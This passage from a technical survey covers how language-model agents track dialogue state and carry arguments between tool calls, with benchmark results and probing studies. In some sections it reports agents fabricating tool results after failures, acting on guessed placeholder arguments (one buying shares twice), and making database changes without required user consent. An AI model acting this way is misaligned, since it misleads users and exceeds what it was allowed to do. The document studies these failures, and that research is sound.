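These historical scores come from models released between 2021 and 2023. They are easy to misread because some papers emphasize an average of separate scores for each domain. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-4 averaged 62.6% by that measure, but its overall score was 38.7% when every domain had to be right at once.

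GPT-3.5's JGA was 27.0% with Hudeček and Dušek's prompts, 31.5% with Heck and colleagues', 38.6% with function calling, and 61.5% when Feng and colleagues asked about one slot at a time. The model snapshots and dataset versions differ, but the prompting method clearly matters a great deal. The 61.5% result is so far above the others that it would be worth replicating.

A similar JGA doesn't guarantee similar task success either. In tests by Li and colleagues, the open models Zephyr 7B and Vicuna 13B had JGAs of 32.3% and 33.8%, but Zephyr met the user's goal in 57.5% of dialogues and Vicuna in 23.1%.

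### Newer scores, and the trouble with choosing slots

Tracking is still hard for recent general models. Zhu, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on MultiWOZ 2.2. Its joint goal accuracy (JGA) was 32.5% without examples, 38.4% with retrieved examples, and 37.1% when it was asked to reason in writing first. Much stronger models now exist, so these numbers are not a guide to the best agents of late 2026.

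Zhu and colleagues trained small networks on MultiWOZ to name the active slots and used Claude only to fill in the values, which raised joint goal accuracy (JGA) to 65.2%. With Llama 3.1 8B filling in the values instead, JGA was still 63.6%, so the choice between the two language models made little difference once the small networks had chosen the slots.

In Feng and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT got 95.9% of newly mentioned slots right when asked about them one at a time, but 81.5% when it had to return all of them together. It often wrote "none" for a slot that had a value. Hegde and colleagues found that OLMo 7B, an open model, recovered 78.3% of the reference values when the prompt supplied the slot names, but only 53.3% when it had to produce the names too. Precision barely changed (67.8% and 69.2%), so the model was mainly leaving values out.

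A tool schema gives an agent some of the same help, because it lists the arguments that a call must have. The agent is probably more likely to miss optional arguments. A booking without a date fails, but a hotel search without a price range still runs and returns too many hotels.

*Joint Speech and Text Training for LLM-Based End-to-End Spoken Dialogue State Tracking* (2025) tested tracking from audio, where a misheard name can make the state wrong before any reasoning begins. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a JGA of 26.5% on SpokenWOZ and 20.8% on a spoken version of MultiWOZ, while a tuned Gemma 3 12B reached 43.0% and 23.5%. Lin (2025), in *Beyond More Context*, reports a much higher score of 89.35% on the text of MultiWOZ 2.4. However, Lin's comparison table lists several of Feng and colleagues' MultiWOZ 2.2 scores as scores on version 2.0, so the result is hard to rely on.

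### Which examples to put in the prompt

Good examples can make up for much of what a model lacks. Hu and colleagues changed only how they selected Codex's examples, drawing on 5% of the training data:

| How the examples were chosen | JGA |
|---|---|
| At random | 29.8% |
| By general text similarity | 49.2% |
| By a retriever trained to find similar state changes | 58.7% |
| By similarity to the correct answer | 82.9% |

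The last row is an upper bound and can't be used in practice, because it requires knowing the answer in advance. Even in that row, copying the label of the nearest example would have scored only 24.6%, so Codex wasn't simply copying.

Hegde and colleagues studied which other properties of the examples matter, testing three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on MultiWOZ 2.4. They measured precision and recall instead of JGA. The prompt always named the correct domain, which makes the task easier than it would be in live use.

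- **Whose words to search with.** Searching for similar dialogues by the user's messages alone worked better than including the assistant's. With up to ten examples, precision was 69.9% instead of 67.8%, and recall was 80.6% instead of 78.3%.
- **Whose words to show.** Showing only the user's side of the conversation, in both the search and the prompt, raised OLMo's precision from 67.7% to 73.2% and its recall from 78.2% to 79.3%.
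- **How many examples.** Going from three examples to ten raised OLMo's precision from 70.4% to 73.2% but lowered its recall from 81.6% to 79.3%. Mistral 7B hardly changed.
- **Speaker labels.** Removing the "User" and "Agent" tags cost OLMo about two points of recall, and cost the other two models about one.

Most of these effects are small compared with the 25-point loss of recall when OLMo had to name the slots itself. The advice to drop the assistant's messages also seems risky for an agent. If the assistant recommends Quayside Rooms and the user replies "yes, book it", the hotel's name appears only in the assistant's message. An average over all slots can improve even as extraction of such values gets worse.

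### ToolDial: belief states for API calls

MultiWOZ covers a few fixed domains, but an agent may have to find the right API before collecting its arguments. *ToolDial* (Shim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 11,111 dialogues built around 473 real APIs. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues from planned sequences of actions. In some dialogues, the user can't supply a required argument, so the system has to get it by calling another API.

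The belief state in ToolDial records whether the system has settled on an API, which one, and the value of each required and optional argument. A prediction counts as correct only if the entire record matches the true state, ignoring capitalization and special characters. Shim and colleagues tested each model with and without the correct earlier states in its prompt.

| Model | With correct earlier states | Without earlier states |
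|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.4% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 77.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.8% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.4% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned on ToolDial | 92.7% | 72.2% |

The prompts for the models in the right-hand column contained no earlier states, so the models were not building on their own mistakes. But they also had no written record, which shows a model what a state should look like. For the untuned Llama, including the record reduced the number of states with missing argument fields from 2,663 to 1,101. GPT-4o mini did better without the record, and the paper doesn't explain why.

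Accuracy fell as conversations got longer. The tuned Llama produced the right state and next action for 77.1% of user messages, but got every message right in only 28.3% of dialogues. With about 4.5 user messages per dialogue, independent errors would give about 31%, so they roughly account for the low figure. Without earlier states, the model produced no state at all in 1,619 of its 1,873 tracking errors and a wrong value in only 144.

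### Five tracking errors

The table below gives an example of each main error. The missed slot example comes from Hu and colleagues, the wording error from Heck and colleagues, and the unaccepted value from Shim and colleagues. The wrong-domain example is invented, and the missed correction is a conversation from Hu and colleagues with an invented error added.

| Error | Conversation | Tracker's record | Correct record |
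|---|---|---|---|
| Missed slot | The user wants a cheap guesthouse with WiFi and doesn't mind where | type=guest house, internet=yes | the same, plus pricerange=cheap and area=dontcare |
| Value from the wrong domain | The user books a restaurant in the south, then asks for a cheap hotel anywhere in town | hotel-area=south, hotel-pricerange=cheap | hotel-area=dontcare, hotel-pricerange=cheap |
| Non-canonical wording | The user asks for a "high-end" Mexican restaurant | pricerange=high-end | pricerange=expensive |
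| Offered value, not accepted | A search finds two payments, and the assistant asks which one the user means | the first payment's identifier | no identifier yet |
| Missed correction | The user asks for Catalan food, then changes to French | food=catalan | food=french |

Missed slots are common even when the user has plainly agreed to something. In one dialogue, the system recommended the Autumn House and the user said "Yes please", but ChatGPT recorded no hotel name. Heck and colleagues found that ChatGPT missed about 28% of the values that the system had introduced and the user had confirmed. ChatGPT also sometimes filled slots it should have left empty. When a user asked for a taxi from a Pizza Hut, it recorded that the user didn't care which hotel they stayed in.

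The wrong-domain error is hard to avoid because moving a value between domains is sometimes correct. A user who asks for a taxi to "the restaurant" expects the tracker to look up the restaurant's name. ChatGPT detected about 65% of such references and resolved 64% of those correctly, or about 42% overall. Training helps. LDST was correct on 96.4% of 253 test cases marked as containing references, compared with 91.1% for the best earlier tracker.

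Non-canonical wording is the easiest of the five to fix. ChatGPT gave a value outside the permitted list for only 0.1% of the values it had to extract, and a schema that enforces the list would remove those cases. Formats such as "2 pm" and "14:00" need a conversion rule. An unconverted value usually makes a search return nothing, so the developer has a sign that something is wrong.

A missed correction gives no such sign, because the search for Catalan restaurants runs normally and returns real restaurants. Dokme and Heck found that an old value can keep influencing a model even after the user has replaced it. *DarwinTOD* (2026), a dialogue system built on language models, instructs its tracker to replace a value when the user corrects it, to leave unmentioned slots unchanged, and to prefer the current value when the user's message is ambiguous. The last rule protects against accidental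 changes, but it could also make the tracker miss a vaguely phrased correction.

### How much of the error is in the labels

One MultiWOZ user asked for "a place to dine in the centre of town", but the labels in version 2.1 recorded no area, so any tracker that correctly recorded "centre" lost credit for the turn. For version 2.4, Ye and colleagues changed only 2.1% of the slot values in the validation and test sets, but this affected 41% of turns, because a wrong label can carry over into later turns, as a wrong prediction does.

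The table below compares scores before and after the corrections. The last column gives the net fall in the number of failed turns.

| Tracker | Earlier version | MultiWOZ 2.4 | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 56.4% (2.1) | 73.6% | 40% |
| SimpleTOD | 51.8% (2.1) | 57.2% | 11% |
| Codex, with retrieved examples | 50.7% (2.1) | 62.4% | 24% |
| ChatGPT, one slot at a time | 61.5% (2.2) | 83.2% | 56% |
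| LDST | 60.7% (2.2) | 79.9% | 49% |

STAR and SimpleTOD are specialised trackers from 2020 and 2021. Feng and colleagues examined ChatGPT's errors on version 2.2 and attributed 70% of them to the annotations. The 56% fall is broadly consistent with that, but they ran the two tests about two months apart, and the model may have changed in between.

The corrections look sound. Five students compared the labels in 50 dialogues and preferred the new ones in about 20% of cases and the old ones in about 1%. Ye and colleagues also repaired some problems caused by strict matching by putting all times into the 24-hour format and merging variants such as "guest house" and "guest houses". But the two most frequent problems were missing labels and labels for things nobody had mentioned, so spelling differences can't account for most of the noise.

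Some labels remain a matter of opinion. If a user says "the hotel does not need to have internet", the right value could be "no" or "dontcare". If the system mentions that a museum is in the centre and the user only asks for its phone number, MultiWOZ 2.1 counts the area as part of the user's request and 2.4 doesn't. The hotel-type slot is even more ambiguous, because "hotel" is both the general word for a place to stay and one of the slot's values. This slot was LDST's most frequent source of error on the corrected data, and confusion between "hotel" and "not mentioned" in it made up about 9% of all LDST's errors.

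Models still make errors on datasets with cleaner labels. ChatGPT and LDST failed on about 15% of turns in SGD, whose simulated labels contain few mistakes. On ToolDial, whose labels come from the plan behind each dialogue, GPT-4o got about a third of the states wrong when it had no earlier record to consult.

The newest scores are harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues chose MultiWOZ 2.2 because they considered the later corrections irrelevant to their study. Given how far ChatGPT's score moved, the 38.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably understates the model's ability by a wide margin. Claude reached 65.2% on the same labels with trained slot detectors, so label noise alone doesn't explain the difference. But a detector trained on thousands of MultiWOZ dialogues can learn the annotators' habits, such as when to fill in hotel-type, whereas a prompted model has to guess them. Some of the apparent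 improvement in tracking may therefore come from familiarity with those habits.

Developers who write their own schemas can avoid part of this difficulty. Ye and colleagues recommend slots and values that annotators can't confuse, and the same advice applies to tool arguments. An argument called "accommodation type", with "any" as an explicit option, is less ambiguous than one called "type" whose values include "hotel".

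## Carrying values from one tool call to the next

Even a perfect record of the user's wishes isn't enough to complete the invented booking, because the hotel's name comes from a search result.

Suppose the agent then has to send a confirmation with another invented tool, send_confirmation, which takes an email address, a reservation number and a language. The address comes from the user. The reservation number comes from the result of book_hotel, so the agent can't make this call until the booking has gone through. The language defaults to English, and the agent should leave it alone unless the user wants something else. Each argument also has a different likely mistake. The agent might use an address the user has since corrected, call the tool before it has a reservation number, or change the language when nobody asked.

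### How graders check an argument

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard test of individual calls, which compares abstract syntax trees. A parser turns the model's call into a tree, with the function's name at the top and a branch for each argument, and the grader compares this tree with a reference. Spacing and the order of named arguments don't affect the result, but a wrong value does, such as people=3 instead of people=2. No function has to run, so the method extends easily to thousands of functions.

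BFCL can also execute a call. According to EvalScope, a third-party evaluation toolkit, this tests whether the call works in the API system, for example whether a file operation succeeds. This is a weak test of the arguments because a call that books the wrong hotel can also run without error.

Matching each call against a fixed reference works less well in a long conversation, because an agent may reach the right result through different calls. BFCL's third version, which added multi-turn tasks, therefore compares the state of the simulated system with a reference after each turn. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, point out that this grader skips any turn for which the reference contains no call. This matters when an agent should ask a question instead of acting.

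Patil and colleagues found that the best models of the time excelled at single calls, but memory, dynamic decision-making and long-horizon reasoning remained open problems. A score on a long task doesn't show why a value was wrong. To determine that, the experimenter has to know where every value should have come from.

### FuncBenchGen and its hidden dependency graph

In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) built FuncBenchGen to get that control. They start from requests such as "find a sightseeing tour near my hotel tomorrow, and book a taxi for an hour after it ends." The agent has to look up the hotel's location, search for tours near it, pick one by date and availability, and book the taxi for the right time and place. Drawing an arrow from each call to the calls that need its result gives a directed acyclic graph, in which the arrows never form a loop.

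FuncBenchGen generates such graphs at random and hides them from the model:

1. The software draws a graph with a chosen number of required functions and a chosen depth, which is the number of links in the longest chain of dependent calls.
2. It adds irrelevant functions as distractors.
3. It gives each function a random name, such as func_yep, and describes its inputs and output only by made-up types and subtypes. One function's output fits another's input if both the type and the subtype match.
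4. It assigns each variable a random three-digit number. A function returns the correct output only if it receives exactly the right inputs. Otherwise it returns a random wrong number, with no error message.
5. The model gets the functions, the starting values and the name of a target variable. It makes calls until it decides to stop, and then gives the target's value.

In a two-step task, the model might start with the value 731. It passes 731 to func_yep, which returns 402, and passes 402 to func_ayj, which returns the target value, 958. If the model passes 731 straight to func_ayj, it gets back another number, say 264, and nothing marks that number as wrong. (All the numbers except 731 are invented.)

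The random names and numbers ensure that no model has seen a task before. They also remove clues that real tools provide. A payment method such as credit_card_1061405 doesn't look like a date, and many real APIs report an error when they receive an unknown identifier. FuncBenchGen is therefore a stress test, and its success rates don't predict how often an agent would fail in a shop or a bank.

Maekawa and colleagues tested seven models with 5, 10 or 20 required functions and up to 40 distractors. They stopped any run that used twice the minimum number of calls.

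| Model | 5 required functions | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The settings give 200, 450 and 500 tasks per model for the three sizes, so GPT-5's steep fall isn't noise. Its successful runs were fairly efficient, averaging 22.0 calls where 20 were necessary.

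### Depth and distractors

The number of calls explains only part of this fall. With ten required functions and a depth of 1, nine functions take only starting values and the tenth takes all nine of their outputs. GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of these tasks, more than its average with five functions. At depths between 4 and 8, still with ten functions, it solved less than 30%.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 succeeded slightly more often when the graph was close to a single chain. Maekawa and colleagues suggest that a chain leaves fewer decisions at each step. Larger tasks can also be deeper, with up to 19 links for 20 functions but at most four for five functions, so the averages in the table mix the effects of size and depth. In a further test with 40 required functions, GPT-5 solved no tasks with a depth of 9 or more.

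The worst distractors were irrelevant functions that accept the output of a required function. For example, a shop's agent that has just found a customer's number might see a dozen tools that accept it, only one of which leads to the refund. These connected distractors severely lowered success for every model. Unconnected distractors had mixed effects, and GPT-5 did better with them than with no distractors.

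Distractors hardly affected GPT-5 on the longest tasks. With 20 required functions, it solved 14.0% of tasks without distractors and 15.0% overall. With five, it solved 80.0% without distractors and 72.5% overall, though the 80.0% comes from only 20 tasks. Reasoning helped a lot. When Maekawa and colleagues cut GPT-5's thinking budget from medium to minimal, its success rate with five functions fell below 20% in every setting that had distractors.

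### Which errors count as state tracking

FuncBenchGen logs every call, so the software can classify each error without human judgement. It checks, in order, whether the function exists, whether the call has the right number of inputs, whether the model has already obtained the values the function needs, and whether the model passes the right values. The software labels the error according to the first check that fails.

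| Model | Value not yet known | Incorrect value | No such function, or wrong number of inputs | Errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 20.4% | 0.0% | 6,054 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0.0% | 13,180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 28.3% | 2.6% | 5,756 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.3% | 17.9% | 0.9% | 235 |
| Qwen3 235B | 74.0% | 25.8% | 0.1% | 9,472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.2% | 26.8% | 0.0% | 3,597 |
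| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0.0% | 8,560 |

There are almost no errors of form, as expected of models that write valid output for simple schemas. Two of GPT-5's failures illustrate the other columns. In one run, it never called two functions it needed and twice called the target function with numbers from elsewhere, which counts as a value not yet known under the definitions above. In another, it got the right value from func_hoj on its fifth call but passed on a distractor's output instead four calls later, which counts as an incorrect value.

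The error classification by Maekawa and colleagues only partly supports their main claim, which is that strong models pass on "incorrect or stale argument values" and that this reveals "brittle state tracking". They classify incorrect values as state-tracking errors, and values not yet known as errors in the sequence of calls. By those labels, state tracking accounts for 18% to 33% of errors, depending on the model.

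Premature tool calls can reasonably be read as a failure to track which variables have been established, since knowing what you don't have yet is arguably part of knowing the current state. But an agent that books the taxi before it knows when the tour ends may never have worked out that the taxi depends on the tour, and perfect memory for past results wouldn't help with that. The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem across several benchmarks, where failure often comes from building the wrong dependency graph.

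The results on tasks with a depth of 1 also suggest that the difficulty is planning. In these tasks, GPT-5 nearly always succeeded in carrying nine separate numbers into one final call, often with distractors present. It struggled with deep graphs, where it had to infer which result was needed for which later call.

"Stale" is also a loose description. Every variable in FuncBenchGen keeps one correct value, and no user changes their mind. A value can become outdated only if the model gets a wrong number from a bad call, repeats the call correctly, and then uses the old number.

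The error counts also tally erroneous calls rather than their causes, and one early mistake can produce a wrong number that spoils several later calls. GPT-5's success rates imply about 760 failed tasks, so its 6,054 errors come to roughly eight per failed task. On balance, FuncBenchGen is better evidence that the models of 2025 struggled to order dependent calls than that they lost values they already had.

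### Restating the known values

Maekawa and colleagues use a simple remedy in which each function call returns its own output plus a list of every variable value the model has found so far. The list only repeats what is already in the conversation, including wrong values from bad calls.

With five required functions, this raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3%. The baseline is lower than the 72.5% in the table because this comparison leaves out the unconnected distractors, which GPT-5 handled better. The design implies 80 tasks per condition, so GPT-5 solved 65 tasks instead of 50. With samples this small, the true gain could plausibly be from about 5 to 32 points. Results with ten required functions were similar.

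Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 improved slightly at best with this remedy. Maekawa and colleagues suspect that these models couldn't make good use of the extra text. A simpler explanation for Gemini 2.5 Flash may be that it stopped before a list of known values could help much, since it made only about one call on average in the tasks it failed. In *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais review 27 papers on agent failures and find, more generally, that additional scaffolding doesn't consistently improve reliability.

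GPT-5's gain isn't enough to show that the problem was memory, because a list of what is known also makes it easier to see what is missing. The list could therefore prevent premature calls as well as copying errors. The interruption alone might also help, which is why later work on keeping state outside the model includes a control with content-free refreshes. Developers can benefit without knowing the cause, since the list requires only a small wrapper around existing tools, but they should test it on their own model first.

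### Chained calls in 2026

GPT-5's 15.0% result doesn't show what agents can do now, because the model dates from August 2025 and much stronger ones have appeared since. Newer results come from other benchmarks, so they aren't directly comparable.

*E-Bench* (2026) is a synthetic benchmark in which agents must find hidden data and combine several tool calls before they change a database. The best of 11 frontier models averaged 73.79% over three attempts, and none solved as many as 60% of the tasks on all three. Every model improved when it could also run code, but the best still solved fewer than 70% on all three attempts.

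Consistent with the FuncBenchGen results, code helps by passing the output of one call straight into the next, so the model doesn't have to copy it. According to *E-Bench*, strong agents used code to batch their calls when they gathered, filtered and added up data. Decisions that cascaded from one record to another remained hard, and the model still has to work out those dependencies before it can write them into code.

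Zhao and colleagues ran several 2026 models on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. When the user supplied all the necessary information, GPT-5.4 completed 57.0% of conversations, DeepSeek V4 Pro 62.0%, Kimi K2.6 71.0% and GLM 5.1 78.5%. All four made tool calls in at least 99% of these conversations, so they failed by choosing the wrong tool, passing a wrong argument or mistaking the current state. xLAM-2 70B, an older open model trained specifically for tool calls, beat all four with 82.5%, possibly because it was more familiar with BFCL's style of task.

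### When the user changes an argument

Unlike FuncBenchGen, where values stay fixed, *HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes conversations in which users change them. It tested ten models from 2024 on phone-assistant conversations, using 1,063 tools based on popular apps. In one type of conversation, the user corrects an argument before the assistant has made the call, for example by changing the destination of a train journey while answering a question about the date. In another, the user asks about trains to Hoboken as well after the assistant has searched for trains to Boston. The second call should change the destination and keep the station, date and class.

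The score is the progress rate, the share of a conversation's turns that the model gets right before its first mistake. Wang and colleagues compared each set of changed conversations with unchanged versions of the same requests. The margins of error are about two to three points.

| Model | No change | Change before the call | No change | Change after the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.7% | 72.5% | 72.0% | 63.9% |
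| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.3% | 62.0% | 65.7% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.1% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 57.4% |
| Hammer2.1 7B | 53.9% | 49.8% | 54.8% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.7% | 45.8% | 51.7% | 41.8% |

A correction before the tool call did not lower the scores of the two strongest models, but a change after the call lowered every model's score, including GPT-4o's by 12 points. Wang and colleagues think models treat a call as finished once it has run and then disregard the earlier input. The change of area in the invented booking came after the call, so it is an example of the harder case.

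Part of the second drop is probably arithmetic, though. The change adds a turn, and the progress rate divides by the total number of turns. A model that gets the first of two turns right and then fails scores 1/2. With a third turn, the same performance scores 1/3. Any extra turn also gives the model another chance to fail. The drop therefore overstates how much the change itself confuses a model.

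Users also refer to values instead of stating them, such as by answering a question about the date with "the time mentioned in the Facebook post". Replacing a stated value with such a reference lowered GPT-4o's progress rate from 74.4% to 66.3% and Hammer2.1 7B's from 60.6% to 46.3%.

### Tool results that models ignore or invent

An agent can also fail to use a value that a tool has just returned. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests this with 750 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each question requires a tool, which returns a value that differs from the one the model has probably memorised, such as an unexpected share price. If the final answer contains the memorised value, the model didn't use the result. Another 250 questions come with the same tools but don't need them.

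A rule-based program and two language models labelled each response, and the majority decided the final label. The table shows six of the 19 models. The first four columns of figures cover the questions that require a tool, and the last covers those that don't.

| Model | Used the result correctly | Made no call | Ignored the result | Invented details | Called a tool needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
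| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Most failures happened before the tool returned a value. Except for the two Llama models, which date from 2024, every model skipped the call in 12% to 29% of cases, but ignored the result in less than 6% and invented details in less than 3%. Current models are therefore good at copying a single newly returned value into an answer. Soni's questions have a single turn, so they don't test whether models retain the value over a long conversation.

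Models seem more likely to ignore a tool's result when it is a familiar kind of figure. Excluding the Llama models, the median rate of ignored results was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, based only on the rule-based labels, which are stricter about wording. Soni cautions that the difference may reflect the particular values chosen for each field.

Two small models that Soni left out of the ranking never made a valid call on the questions that needed one, though for one of them the software that reads the calls may have been part of the cause. In several cases the models still wrote answers that looked like tool reports, with plausible figures. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines a related case, in which an agent makes a well-formed call, the tool fails, and the agent states a value that the tool never returned. Most benchmarks score such an answer the same as an honest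 report of the failure because both leave the question unanswered, even though the honest report is far better for a user.

### Guessing a missing argument instead of asking

When a required argument is missing and no tool can supply it, the agent should ask the user. BFCL tests this by removing a required argument from one of the user's messages and supplying it in the next. Zhao and colleagues ran 26 models on 200 such conversations and recorded whether the model asked a question at any point and whether BFCL's grader passed the conversation. The last column below shows the pass rate on BFCL's ordinary multi-turn tasks, where nothing is missing.

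| Model | Asked | Passed | Passed with nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 41.0% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.0% | 45.5% | 62.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.5% | 62.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 39.5% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.0% | 55.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.5% | 57.0% |
| xLAM-2 70B | 8.5% | 74.5% | 82.5% |

The model with the highest pass rate hardly ever requested missing values from the user. Such a model may instead use a placeholder, such as "my_token" for an access token. BFCL's grader skips that turn because the reference contains no call there. The user then supplies the real value, the model makes the correct call, and the final state matches the reference, although a real system might have acted on the placeholder.

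Sometimes the early call does lasting harm even in the simulation. In a related test, BFCL withholds a function, rather than an argument, for one turn. A smaller xLAM model called the missing function anyway to buy Tesla shares, then called it again once it became available, placing the order twice.

At the other extreme, GPT-5 almost always asked but passed only 41.0% of conversations, so asking doesn't ensure that the agent uses the answer correctly. In BIRD-INTERACT, the same model failed to ask for the right information when writing SQL. The measure is also lenient because it counts a question at any turn, and Zhao and colleagues detect questions from textual cues. A recount by turn for seven model families confirmed the overall pattern.

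Zhao and colleagues showed through an intervention on six models that unjustified calls cause some of the failures. They replaced suspect calls with a fixed refusal to act, but only at the turn where information was missing. Pass rates rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, and GPT-5.4's rose from 41.5% to 52.0% on the tasks with a missing argument. Deployed agents can't use this method because it relies on the benchmark to identify the right turn. In a second version, the software withdrew the first suspect call wherever it occurred and told the model not to call a tool. Pass rates fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, and for the open models, more than half of these interventions occurred at turns where a call was appropriate.

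Agents should also ask before they make a change that the user may not want. Zhao and colleagues checked this on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Its written policy requires the user's consent before every change to the database. GPT-5.4 obtained consent for all its changes, although it was also the judge. Qwen3 14B obtained consent for 28.8% of its changes in the airline domain and 34.2% in retail. The benchmark's score does not measure compliance with this rule, so an agent can break it and still pass.

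Developers can use ordinary code to help decide when to ask for missing arguments. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to write a call at every turn with whatever arguments it had, while code compared the call with the function's definition and identified what to ask for. In 100 test conversations, this version succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 68% for a version trained to decide for itself when to ask. The method still depends on the model leaving unknown arguments blank, because the code can detect an empty argument but not a guessed value.

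## How a model represents current and outdated values

An agent keeps no written belief state, so anything its model computes about which values are current exists only as numbers inside the network. Researchers can read and change those numbers in open-weight models, which lets them test whether the current value is missing, confused with the old one, or present but not used.

### Probes and masks

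A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, gives each token a list of numbers called a hidden state and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, attention lets a position take in information from earlier positions. The model computes the first word of a query from the hidden state at the position just before it. Dokme and Heck call this position the decision site.

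A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to guess a fact from a hidden state. To estimate whether slot $s$, such as hotel-area, is active, it takes a weighted sum of the hidden state $h$ and squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p_s = \sigma(w_s \cdot h + b_s)$$

Researchers fit the weights $w_s$ and the constant $b_s$ on labelled dialogues, then test the probe on other labelled dialogues. High accuracy means the hidden state contains the fact in an easily extracted form.

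A model may represent a fact without using it. To test whether the model uses the fact, experimenters have to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes. One method is activation patching, described by Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, which replaces hidden states with those from a different input. Another is attention masking, which stops later positions from attending to chosen words. As a control, experimenters mask an equally long stretch of text elsewhere.

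Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that probes could detect information in a model that the model didn't use. When models read sentences such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could detect the removal at both "jar" and "2", and more accurately at "2". Erasing the signal at "jar" often made CodeLlama 13B list the removed object again, but erasing it at "2" did not.

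A failed probe is hard to interpret, because the information may be at another position or in a form that the probe can't extract.

### Slots are readable before their values

Dokme and Heck probed eight instruction-tuned models from 2024 and early 2025, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On MultiWOZ, their probes at the decision site recovered much of the belief state's structure. F1 was 0.93 to 0.98 for the active domain, 0.75 to 0.81 for the active slots, and 0.66 to 0.80 for the information the user had requested.

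Exact values were much harder to read there. The table shows how often a probe identified a value where the user stated it, at the decision site three turns later, and after the experimenters added the slot's name to the start of the query, as in "domain: hotel; area:". All three columns cover the same 3,255 cases.

| Model | At the mention | At the decision site | After the slot name |
|---|---|---|---|
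| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.0% | 18.2% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.9% | 24.0% | 90.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.2% | 18.4% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 98.7% | 21.5% | 87.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 99.3% | 18.6% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 98.5% | 20.6% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96.1% | 20.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.5% | 31.3% | 94.2% |

The first column is unsurprising, since the word itself is at that position. The jump between the other two columns suggests that a model mostly fetches a value once it has begun to fill in the slot, instead of holding all the values ready before it acts. Some values stayed hard to read even after the slot name. In Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy at that point was 82% to 98% for slots with a short list of options, but 3% to 36% for names, times and booking counts.

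### Tracking objects in boxes

Research on entity tracking supports the same conclusion. In a task that Kim and Schuster introduced in 2023, a model is given the contents of seven boxes, then up to twelve operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and has to list the final contents. Tang and colleagues used the task to test whether models keep an updated record of what each box contains. At the last word of "Box 1 contains the", probes on CodeLlama 13B detected whether a given object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for the location of every object, regardless of which box was queried, stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing.

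So the model gathers the relevant information when the question names a box, much as the models in the dialogue study did when the query named a slot. It also doesn't process the operations in order. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but Tang and colleagues found no such sequence.

To gather the right items, a model has to link each object to its box. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that it attaches the same abstract label, a binding ID, to an entity and its attribute, and answers a question by finding the attribute with the matching label. When they swapped the hidden states of two attributes, the model still paired each with its original entity, so the label moves with the hidden state regardless of its position in the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues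 (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found in nine models that labels based on order of mention work well near the start and end of a text but become unreliable in the middle, where the models rely more on the words themselves.

Those two studies didn't involve changing values. When Tang and colleagues added changes, they found that CodeLlama marks a removed object as gone altogether rather than gone from one particular box. This shortcut gives the right answer in the original task, where each object exists only once. They then wrote 300 examples of each of three situations in which the shortcut should fail, and measured how often the models wrongly left the object out.

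| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
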